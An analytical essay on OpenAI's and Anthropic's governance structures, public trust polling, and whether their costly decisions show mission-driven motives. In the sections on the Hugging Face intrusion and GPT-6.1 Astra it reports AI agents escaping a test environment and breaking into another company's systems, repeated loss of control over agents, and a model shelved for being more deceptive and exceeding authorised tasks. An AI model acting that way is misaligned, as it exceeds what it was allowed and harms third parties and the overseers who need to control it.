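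The consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient published a May 2026 poll of 1,566 registered voters. According to Veleonis' press release, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average margin of 20 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and X/xAI unfavourably by margins of 20 to 42 points. When asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first among the companies with 10%.

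If voters knew and cared about the labs' structures, they might rate OpenAI and Anthropic as more responsible than Google. But Google has had decades to win people over with useful products, and the poll can't separate that advantage from the effect of governance. Many voters also knew very little about the labs. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 American adults, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. People who haven't heard of Claude, Anthropic's main product, are unlikely to know about the company's trust.

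Other polls used different questions and also found widespread distrust:

- Pew found in June 2026 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, as The Next Web reported.
- Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults by phone in spring 2026. Only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47% said they were not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.
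- CNBC polled Americans aged 18 to 34. More than two-thirds distrusted Altman and Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, along with every other technology chief executive in the poll, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and thought one of the few ways to win people over was "actually curing cancer". If he is right, the public will judge labs by what they achieve, and governance will matter mainly to smaller audiences. Those audiences may also trust AI companies more to begin with. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a net 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22.

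Fathom's *AI Governance* found that Americans trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than technology companies or government to make sure AI has guardrails. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that researchers at nonprofits were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, although one person in five trusted nobody. Both results are about nonprofits that watch AI companies from outside. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and gets richer when the company's shares rise, so people may not trust it as much.

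Even before ChatGPT, Americans did not clearly trust nonprofits more than other organizations to develop AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report published in 2019. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) says that about half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, and that confidence in technology companies and nonprofits was slightly lower.

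There is hardly any polling on OpenAI's restructuring itself. Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026) reports a survey of 137 Americans during the Musk trial, in which 45% said their main concern was AI companies putting profits before safety. The margin of error is about 8 points. Respondents were also told that the trial was about controlling "profit motives", which probably influenced their answers. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that OpenAI's turn towards profit had partly soured public opinion of the company. That is plausible, but the Pew survey it mentions was about AI in general, and found that half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

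### The missing experiment

None of these polls varied only a company's structure, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The distrust they found could mean that people don't know about the labs' structures, or that they know and aren't impressed. If 10% of people knew that a charity controls OpenAI, and knowing this made them 20 percentage points more likely to trust the company, overall trust would be only 2 points higher than if nobody knew. That difference would be easy to miss among the other influences on public opinion.

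Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that could test what the public infers from nonprofit status. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal randomly favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. These features varied independently, so the effect of each could be measured separately. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference for government regulation over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large, and in Brazil people slightly preferred self-regulation.

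A similar experiment could describe pairs of imaginary AI labs with randomly chosen products, revenues and safety records. The descriptions would also vary who elects the board (shareholders, founders, a charity or independent trustees), whether investors' returns are capped, and whether the founders can undo the arrangement. The experiment could adapt a question from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) about whether people trust the makers of large language models to "put safety over profits". That study combined the answers with those to two other questions into a general score for trust in the industry, but the new experiment would report the answers to this question separately.

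Some people would also learn that most of the charity's directors sit on the company's board. If mentioning a charity raised trust, and trust stayed just as high with this extra fact, people would be responding to the label. If the fact removed most of the increase, they would be paying attention to how the control worked. Another group would read about the real OpenAI and Anthropic, to test whether the companies' reputations affect trust more than their structures do.

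If about half of people trusted an ordinary lab and charity control raised that share by 3 percentage points, a simple comparison would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person about several pairs, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, would reduce the number needed.

### The wording of OpenAI's mission

People who don't know OpenAI's structure may still notice a change in its mission statement. American charities describe their missions in annual tax forms, which the Internal Revenue Service makes public. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, filed in November 2025, it described its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

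In a February 2026 article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, drew attention to the change. He thinks it shows that OpenAI now prioritises its profits over the safety of its products. He also expects it to be harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that its mission "remains the same", but that was six months before it filed the form, so it was not replying to Ebrahim. OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires progress on safety. The new sentence also closely follows the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI's lawyers may simply have wanted the documents to match.

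The word "safely" was never strong evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a profit-driven lab could easily have used it too. Removing it is somewhat more informative, since a lab that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to remove it. But OpenAI faced lawsuits over the safety of its products, and a careful lawyer might have advised any company in that position to promise less. If 20% of mission-driven labs and 40% of profit-driven labs would have dropped the word, an outsider who had put the chance that OpenAI was mission-driven at 30% should lower it to about 18%.

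The phrase about financial return was no longer true, so deleting it made the tax form more accurate. OpenAI's 2024 funding terms had already shown that it needed to satisfy investors, and they are much better evidence of this than the form's wording.

Ebrahim's concern about accountability deserves more weight, because the company's directors must decide safety questions based on the mission alone. If the mission is for AI to benefit humanity "safely", a director who wants to release a risky model has to explain why it is safe enough. Without that word, the director can argue more easily that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner. OpenAI lost a useful argument for caution when it dropped the word, but it kept its main safeguard, because the safety committee's power to halt a release doesn't depend on the mission's wording.

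### Who explains the documents to the public

Few people will read a lab's charter or the attorney-general agreement, so most depend on others to explain them. Not For Private Gain published a table comparing OpenAI's earlier structure, its December 2024 plan and the final result on points such as whether profit ranks below the mission. Readers can follow the table without knowing corporate law, but they also need other accounts because the group opposed the restructuring and chose which points to compare. For example, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, published Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett's explanation of why OpenAI had found its nonprofit form restrictive.

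Former employees can describe what the documents leave out, such as what leaders promised recruits or how managers reacted to safety objections. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts, but an account is more convincing when several people from different teams give it. The public seems to value this kind of information. In the 2025 *Carnegie California AI Survey*, a large majority of the 1,601 Californians surveyed supported legal protection for whistleblowers (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025).

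News reports can confuse readers even when each one is accurate. Fortune (2025) reported in May that OpenAI had scrapped its plan to become an independent for-profit company. In October, Common Dreams reported that OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company. Both were right, because the business had been a for-profit since 2019 and the nonprofit still controlled it after the restructuring. But someone who saw only the headlines might have thought that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit.

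Experts can make mistakes too. Ebrahim wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control by holding only 26% of the shares, though he noted later in the same article that it appoints all of the company's directors. Others thought the nonprofit had become a private foundation because of its new name, the OpenAI Foundation, and Aprill corrected them.

The need to get attention can make campaigners less precise. More than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general to protect "up to $300 billion" of OpenAI's charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That was roughly the value of the entire company in spring 2025, including what it owed to investors. If Levine was right that the old caps let investors take about $272 billion, paying out the company's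 full value then would have left the nonprofit only about $28 billion. The nonprofit's claim on future growth was worth more than that, but nobody could value it exactly. The $300 billion figure was easier to understand and probably helped the campaign, but it made the charity look much richer than it was.

The labels also cause confusion. Bohinc and Schwartz (2021), in *Social Enterprise Law*, complain that benefit-corporation status covers both companies that put a social mission first and companies that merely try to make money responsibly. They want the law to reserve a separate label for the first group, with rules on governance, spending and public reporting. Legal scholars sometimes use the existing terms differently, too. Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise", although it is a for-profit company whose founders share control with the trust. Readers could wrongly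 infer from the term that Anthropic can't pay profits to its owners.

Better explanations would still leave out whatever a lab keeps private. While OpenAI's restructuring was under discussion, the Capitol Weekly opinion article *Public needs more details on OpenAI restructure proposal* objected that the plans were "remarkably short on details". OpenAI has since published much more, but not the safety committee's contract, so journalists still can't tell readers exactly which decisions the committee can block.

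## What the labs did when the mission was costly

Outsiders who can't read a lab's private contracts can still see what it does when safety and money conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced such conflicts since 2023. Applying the same four tests to each makes their decisions easier to interpret.

### Four tests for a costly decision

- **Cost:** Did the lab give up a significant amount of money, computing power or time?
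- **Imitation:** Would a profit-driven lab in the same position have done the same?
- **Cause:** Did the nonprofit or trust bring the decision about, or would managers have made it anyway?
- **Verification:** Can outsiders confirm what happened without relying on the lab's own account?

The cost and imitation tests help outsiders judge the leaders' motives, while the cause test helps them judge whether the structure works. When a decision favoured profit, outsiders should reverse the tests and ask what the lab saved, whether a mission-driven lab might have done the same, and whether the nonprofit or trust tried to prevent it.

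The imitation test is the hardest to apply because safety measures often protect revenue too. A company that withdraws a model for disobeying instructions may be trying to protect the public or to keep customers who would otherwise have cancelled their subscriptions.

### OpenAI's computing promise and its safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

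OpenAI spent almost nothing to make the promise, which helped it recruit safety researchers, so a profit-driven lab would gladly have made it too. Keeping the promise would have been expensive at first but less so each year, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the whole amount promised would have been less than 1% of it by 2026. OpenAI published no total and no schedule, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's progress and had to rely on what former staff told reporters.

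It is unclear what the nonprofit's board did about the promise. Its safety committee could not have insisted on it from the start, because the committee was formed in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

*OpenAI Report Card* lists the later closures of the AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams. Preparedness assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026 and made senior people in other teams responsible for particular dangers, such as biological weapons. OpenAI reportedly described the cuts as streamlining before its IPO. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

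Even the date of the team's closure is uncertain. The critics' report card puts it just before OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, while Engadget puts it afterwards. Closing the team after the break-in would look much worse.

Moving safety specialists into product teams could give them more influence over products, but it also makes it harder for them to object as a group. A profit-driven lab preparing to sell shares would have good reason to want that. The team closures are therefore modest evidence that OpenAI's motives were commercial. It is unclear whether the Foundation or its safety committee approved any of them.

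Some of the people who could have told outsiders more have left OpenAI. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, both departed in 2026. In October the company dismissed three safety employees who had helped investigate the July incident. They published a letter answering allegations about why they were dismissed, and OpenAI replied with a memo to staff and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The former employees and the company disagree, so outsiders can't assume that either account is complete.

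### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this, so the decisions to judge are the ones employees made beforehand about how closely to watch the agents and whether to stop the tests.

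An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI repaired a server that the agents had crashed and resumed testing a few days later. It was not running its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests, although it had publicly stressed the importance of such monitoring.

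OpenAI saved time by continuing, and probably some computing power by not monitoring. A profit-driven lab would have been tempted to do the same, but a mission-driven lab could also have made these mistakes through haste or poor communication. The mistakes are therefore better evidence of weak oversight than of greed. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, though Not For Private Gain describes those cases as less serious. Meta is an ordinary for-profit company, so labs with three very different structures all failed to contain their models.

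In response, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. If the hold began when OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

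A profit-driven lab would probably have paused too. OpenAI had lost control of its own models, could expect lawsuits, and wanted to go public within a year or so. It had another reason to tighten security, because it thought its forthcoming Astra models might have dangerous hacking abilities of their own.

The safety committee's only known role came after the intrusion. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In its August account, OpenAI credits outside advisers but does not mention the committee. It is unclear whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings or had any part in the decision to resume testing.

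OpenAI's leaders have also described the Foundation's job inconsistently. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation wrote in September, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, that the committee governs safety practices "across all of OpenAI". The attorney-general agreement supports the September description, but Taylor's testimony may better reflect how he saw the Foundation before the intrusion.

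### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the intrusion the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified.

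Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that each case was a cyberattack.

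The fines could be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a requested penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but court-ordered changes to testing would probably still cost OpenAI more.

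Bonta is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to restrain the company. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of charitable funds. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes forward, both sides will probably have to exchange internal documents, which could show what the safety committee knew before July. Those documents would be much better evidence than the company's statements or its critics' suspicions.

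### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's strongest claim to have put safety first came two months after the intrusion. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

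OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales from a new flagship model while it was trying to impress future shareholders. It may have recovered much of what it spent on training by using the work in the next version. The decision also had commercial benefits, since businesses don't want to give a deceptive agent access to their email and bank accounts. Investigators were already asking about the July intrusion, so a release could have been very expensive for a profit-driven lab too.

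Shelving the model is still some evidence of restraint, because many companies would have released it with a warning and promised to fix it later. Outsiders can read press reports and OpenAI's statements, but they can't see the test results.

The safety committee has the power to stop this kind of release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more data had held up other models. OpenAI shelved Astra four months later, and it is unclear whether the committee had a part in that decision. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to release the model, that would be the best evidence so far that the Foundation's control works. OpenAI could disclose whether this happened without publishing anything a competitor could use.

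Not For Private Gain also criticises how OpenAI prepared for the Astra models. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, called for an update before any model reached the "critical" level. OpenAI had not made that update when it announced that Astra had reached the critical level in hacking. It did adopt new safeguards, but it chose them when it already had a model that needed them. Managers under pressure to release a product can more easily choose convenient rules if none were written in advance.

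### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other government suppliers from using Anthropic's products. The Next Web gave this account in October 2026.

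The military contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. That is about 4% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic took in during 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. The designation could cost it much more, because companies that sell to the Pentagon may drop Claude to be safe. A California federal court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

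A competitor's response makes the imitation test easier to apply than usual. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump ordering an end to Anthropic's government contracts, according to the headline of a Fortune report that Not For Private Gain cites. The comparison is imperfect because Altman said OpenAI's agreement included similar limits. Anthropic may also have expected its refusal to win over customers and researchers. Still, Anthropic kept refusing after the government threatened a penalty of unknown size, which a lab interested only in profit would have been less likely to do.

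Outsiders can verify this decision better than any of the others because Anthropic and the American government disputed the facts in court, and the government had no reason to make the company look principled. In the other cases, most of the evidence comes from the lab itself or from its critics.

The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up money for a principle, but weaker evidence that they would hold back a dangerous model. A company could feel strongly about surveillance and still believe it must build the most capable AI before its rivals do. It is unclear whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust had any part in the refusal. The directors it elected may have discussed the matter on Anthropic's board, but that would not show that they changed the outcome.

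### Anthropic's scaling policy and its training delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. The original version committed Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

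The old commitment, like OpenAI's profit caps, would have been most restrictive when the company had the most to gain from removing it. Dropping it freed Anthropic from a pause that could have lasted months. A profit-driven lab would have done the same, but so might a mission-driven lab that sincerely believed pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The change is therefore weak evidence about motives, but it shows that Anthropic could withdraw an important safety promise before anyone had to enforce it. Anyone can verify the withdrawal by comparing the two versions. The trust's part in the change is unclear.

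Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), describes both steps as unilateral. A month earlier, he had read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most slowdowns unless the whole industry took part.

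Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what the training delay might cost. It made $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. If the delay set all of its growth back by six weeks, revenue for that quarter would be about $2.6 billion lower. AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) puts Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at roughly $1,270 billion, so the loss would be only about 0.2% of that value.

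The real effect is probably much smaller, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If its growth slipped by three days, Anthropic would lose about $200 million a quarter. The same estimate suggests that the delay gives the public very little time, though Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make the next model safer. The pause on releases may cost more than the training delay, depending on how long the filters take.

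A profit-driven lab might accept such a delay for good publicity, or to support laws that would slow its competitors. Amodei proposed such laws in the same essay, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". But Anthropic had just raised about $79 billion and did not need to impress investors that month. The delay is some evidence of good motives, but weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal.

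Outsiders also can't easily verify that Anthropic delayed training by six weeks for the sake of its mission. They don't know when training would otherwise have started, and the schedule may already have slipped for technical reasons. It is unclear whether the trust asked for the delay, approved it or merely heard about it.

### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

The law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) makes a broader comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. All three have promised to benefit humanity, but Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit company, and OpenAI has changed its structure more than once. Lévesque uses these differences, between companies and over time, to ask whether legal structure affects what the companies do.

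Lévesque concludes that all three labs end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do so because training and running AI models is so expensive that they have to keep raising money, and so can't disappoint investors for long. In an advance summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque predicts that stock-market listings will weaken the labs' incentives to put the mission first but also give activist shareholders new ways to intervene.

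The table applies the four tests to the main decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Decision | Effect on the lab | Would a profit-driven lab do the same? | Part played by the nonprofit or trust | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reportedly withholds promised computing power | Saved computing power | Probably | Unclear | Poorly |
| OpenAI closes safety teams | Probably saved money | Probably | Unclear | Partly; it disputes one closure |
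| OpenAI continues tests despite warnings | Saved time | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses training after the intrusion | Lost several weeks | Probably | Committee oversaw the review; its part in the pause is unclear | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed a flagship model | Possibly | Unclear | Partly |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Lost contracts and gained a damaging label | Less likely | Unclear | Well |
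| Anthropic drops its promise to stop training | Avoided a possible long halt | Probably | Unclear | Well |
| Anthropic delays training | Lost at least six weeks | Possibly | Unclear | Poorly |

Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if it means that the labs always choose money over their mission. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest exception, and OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra may be another. Lévesque could reply that both companies were protecting their long-term profits. That may be true, but almost any decision that doesn't ruin a company can be defended as good for business in the long run. If every such decision counts as serving financial interest, no evidence could prove the conclusion wrong.

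A narrower claim in the advance summary, that structure alone does not force the companies to live up to their missions, fits these cases much better. The nonprofit or trust is not known to have changed the outcome in any of the eight. The best evidence against this claim is the two delays that Kolter described, but he said the company did not resist them, and the public doesn't know which models they affected or how long they lasted.

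Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of structure. Weiss declined to judge these structures by the labs' records partly because "a sample of two firms is too small" for reliable general conclusions. Adding Google helps only a little. Three companies can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking by safety would match a ranking by governance one time in six by chance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, which suggests that the companies differ. But Google DeepMind, which has no charity or trust above it, was also in the top three. Anthropic's lead might come from its trust, or from founders who cared about safety before they created the trust. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue, so it faces less pressure from new investors than the other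 two companies.

Studying OpenAI over time avoids some of these differences but adds others. Between 2019 and 2026 its structure changed, but so did its board, its competitors, its need for money and the power of its models. If its conduct got worse, any of these changes could be the reason.

### Present leaders and their successors

A costly decision can be good evidence about a lab's leaders without being evidence that its structure works. Suppose 200 labs all face a demand like the Pentagon's. Half have mission-driven leaders and half have profit-driven ones, and half of each group have a structure that could force a refusal. Mission-driven leaders refuse 80% of the time with or without such a structure. Profit-driven leaders refuse 80% of the time with one and 10% of the time without one.

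Of the 125 labs that refuse, 80 have a working structure, so an outsider who sees a lab refuse should raise their estimate of the chance that its structure works from 50% to 64%. But mission-driven leaders run 80 of the 125, and only half of those 80 labs have a working structure. An outsider who becomes convinced that the leaders are sincere should therefore lower the estimate back to 50%. Amodei's supporters can't use the refusal to prove both that he is sincere and that the trust would restrain someone less sincere.

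We can tell that a governance structure works when it stops leaders from doing something they want to do. The clearest known attempt to do this was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as CEO less than a week later. Anthropic has had no comparable case, perhaps because its founders and trustees have agreed so far.

Good conduct by a lab's present leaders is weak evidence of how its future leaders will act. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year that people who didn't share the mission took over permanently, mission-driven leaders would have about a 35% chance of still being in charge after ten years. The present leaders' conduct would not improve those odds unless they had done something that constrained their successors or helped choose them.

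The pressure on those successors may be greater. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, the Harvard Law Review work on AI governance, uses the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure and weak legal safeguards gradually wear down a company's social mission. This can happen without any leader abandoning the mission, if each makes a reasonable exception that the next treats as normal. It can also happen under one leader, as Altman ran OpenAI both when it promised the Superalignment team computing power and when it dissolved the team.

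Future leaders may also inherit a different structure. A Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) described in June rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. The same article quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

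## Features that would make the signal credible, and which labs have them

Eight features would make a lab's structure harder for a profit-driven company to copy. Each prevents a particular failure and has its own drawback.

### Who the controllers are

Directors who are independent of the company can reject its plans without reversing their own earlier decisions. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation's board is not very independent. However, independent directors know less about the business and take longer to decide. Independence also depends on who appoints the directors. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so if they became too friendly with management, they could keep choosing people like themselves.

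Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company founded in 1864 that inspects and certifies ships, gives outsiders a say in its governance. According to Hwang and Lund, a foundation owns the whole company, and a 45-member council chooses and pays the foundation's board. Seven Norwegian organisations appoint 19 council members, employees fill seven seats, and the council elects the other 19. The appointing organisations have their own interests. Shipowners pay for inspections and might prefer lenient ones, but insurers pay when ships sink and have reason to want strict ones. An AI lab could aim for a similar balance by letting insurers, universities and consumer groups appoint some of its trustees.

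The legal scholar Emilie Aguirre would require large or listed benefit corporations to put stakeholder representatives on their boards. Hwang and Lund want this to remain voluntary, so that companies can still distinguish themselves by doing it. They also doubt that even a majority of such directors could withstand coordinated shareholder pressure.

People who control a lab but have no financial stake in it don't lose money when they delay a product, though they also have less reason to notice waste. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke joined them in July. But the trustees only choose directors, and those directors may own stock. Reed Hastings, a director, had 9,410 shares before the IPO, according to Financial Express, worth about $1.1 million at the price on 3 December. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*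 (2026) puts each founder's stake at over $20 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, Hastings would lose about $57,000 and each founder would lose more than $1 billion.

Controllers also need their own staff, information and money, or they will hear about dangers only from the managers they are meant to check. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs Anthropic's trust, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October. Trustees with these backgrounds would need specialists to examine a model for them. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is unclear whether the trust gets similar notice of an ordinary product release.

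Fifty specialists paid $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The larger drawback is probably the risk of more people knowing the company's secrets. Such a staff would still be one of the cheapest features a lab could add, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown publicly that its controllers have one.

### What makes a structure hard to undo

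If insiders alone can remove a structure, a profit-driven lab can adopt it, benefit from it and then drop it. Requiring an outsider's consent prevents this but also makes a bad design harder to correct. Anthropic deliberately kept a way to change its trust. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment" and explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority was to grow over time.

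The terms have since changed. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. This protects the trust well against investors, because any one founder can block them, but much less well against the founders themselves. The founders are close colleagues with similar fortunes at stake, so they are unlikely to decide independently. Even if they did, and each had a 90% chance of agreeing to dissolve the trust, all seven would agree about 48% of the time. If all seven were driven by profit, they would all agree.

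It is unclear whether the founders' 50.1% of general votes counts towards the shareholder majority. If it does, the founders could form that majority alone. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over safety, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Employees held an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's equity after the listing, so they would have a financial reason to join such an alliance.

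A duty to the mission also needs someone outside the company who can sue over it. Otherwise, the only people able to enforce it may be those who want to ignore it. But competitors or cranks might harass the company with lawsuits. Organically Grown Company, an American produce distributor owned by a purpose trust, addresses this by naming a single "trust enforcer". Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* (2019) explains that the enforcer can examine the company's finances, hear complaints and go to court if the trust neglects its purpose.

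Anthropic and some of its long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, raised the worry that this was a loophole, but also reported advice that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The more serious problem is that stockholders have little reason to sue trustees for being too soft on the company.

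If a lab publishes its governing documents, it can't seem more tightly bound to its mission than it is. Publishing them takes little effort, although it can help opposing lawyers and reveal terms that investors wanted to keep private. Labs with strong terms gain the most from publishing, so outsiders should be a little more sceptical of a lab that keeps its terms secret.

By that standard, both labs deserve some scepticism. In early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither its trust agreement nor a related voting agreement, which loops thought might limit whom the trust could appoint. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had published only the passages it chose to quote from its capped-profit company's operating agreement, so outsiders had to judge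 its best-known promise, that the mission came before profit, from excerpts.

### Sacrifices and interventions that outsiders can check

A company that promises a measurable sacrifice can be caught breaking its word. After the founder of the German optics maker Zeiss died in 1888, his colleague Ernst Abbe put the company under a foundation. Abbe also ruled that nobody there could earn more than 12 times the salary of the lowest-paid worker with two years' service. Anyone with the payroll could check whether Zeiss followed the rule. The drawback is rigidity, since Zeiss might lose a good manager to a competitor without such a limit.

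Anthropic and its founders have made some measurable financial promises. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a fund for public benefit will receive at least 5% of the company's stock, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At the end of the first day of trading, 5% of the company was worth about $63 billion. But a lab could give away even sums this large without ever delaying a model, and a founder with $20 billion would still have $4 billion after donating 80%.

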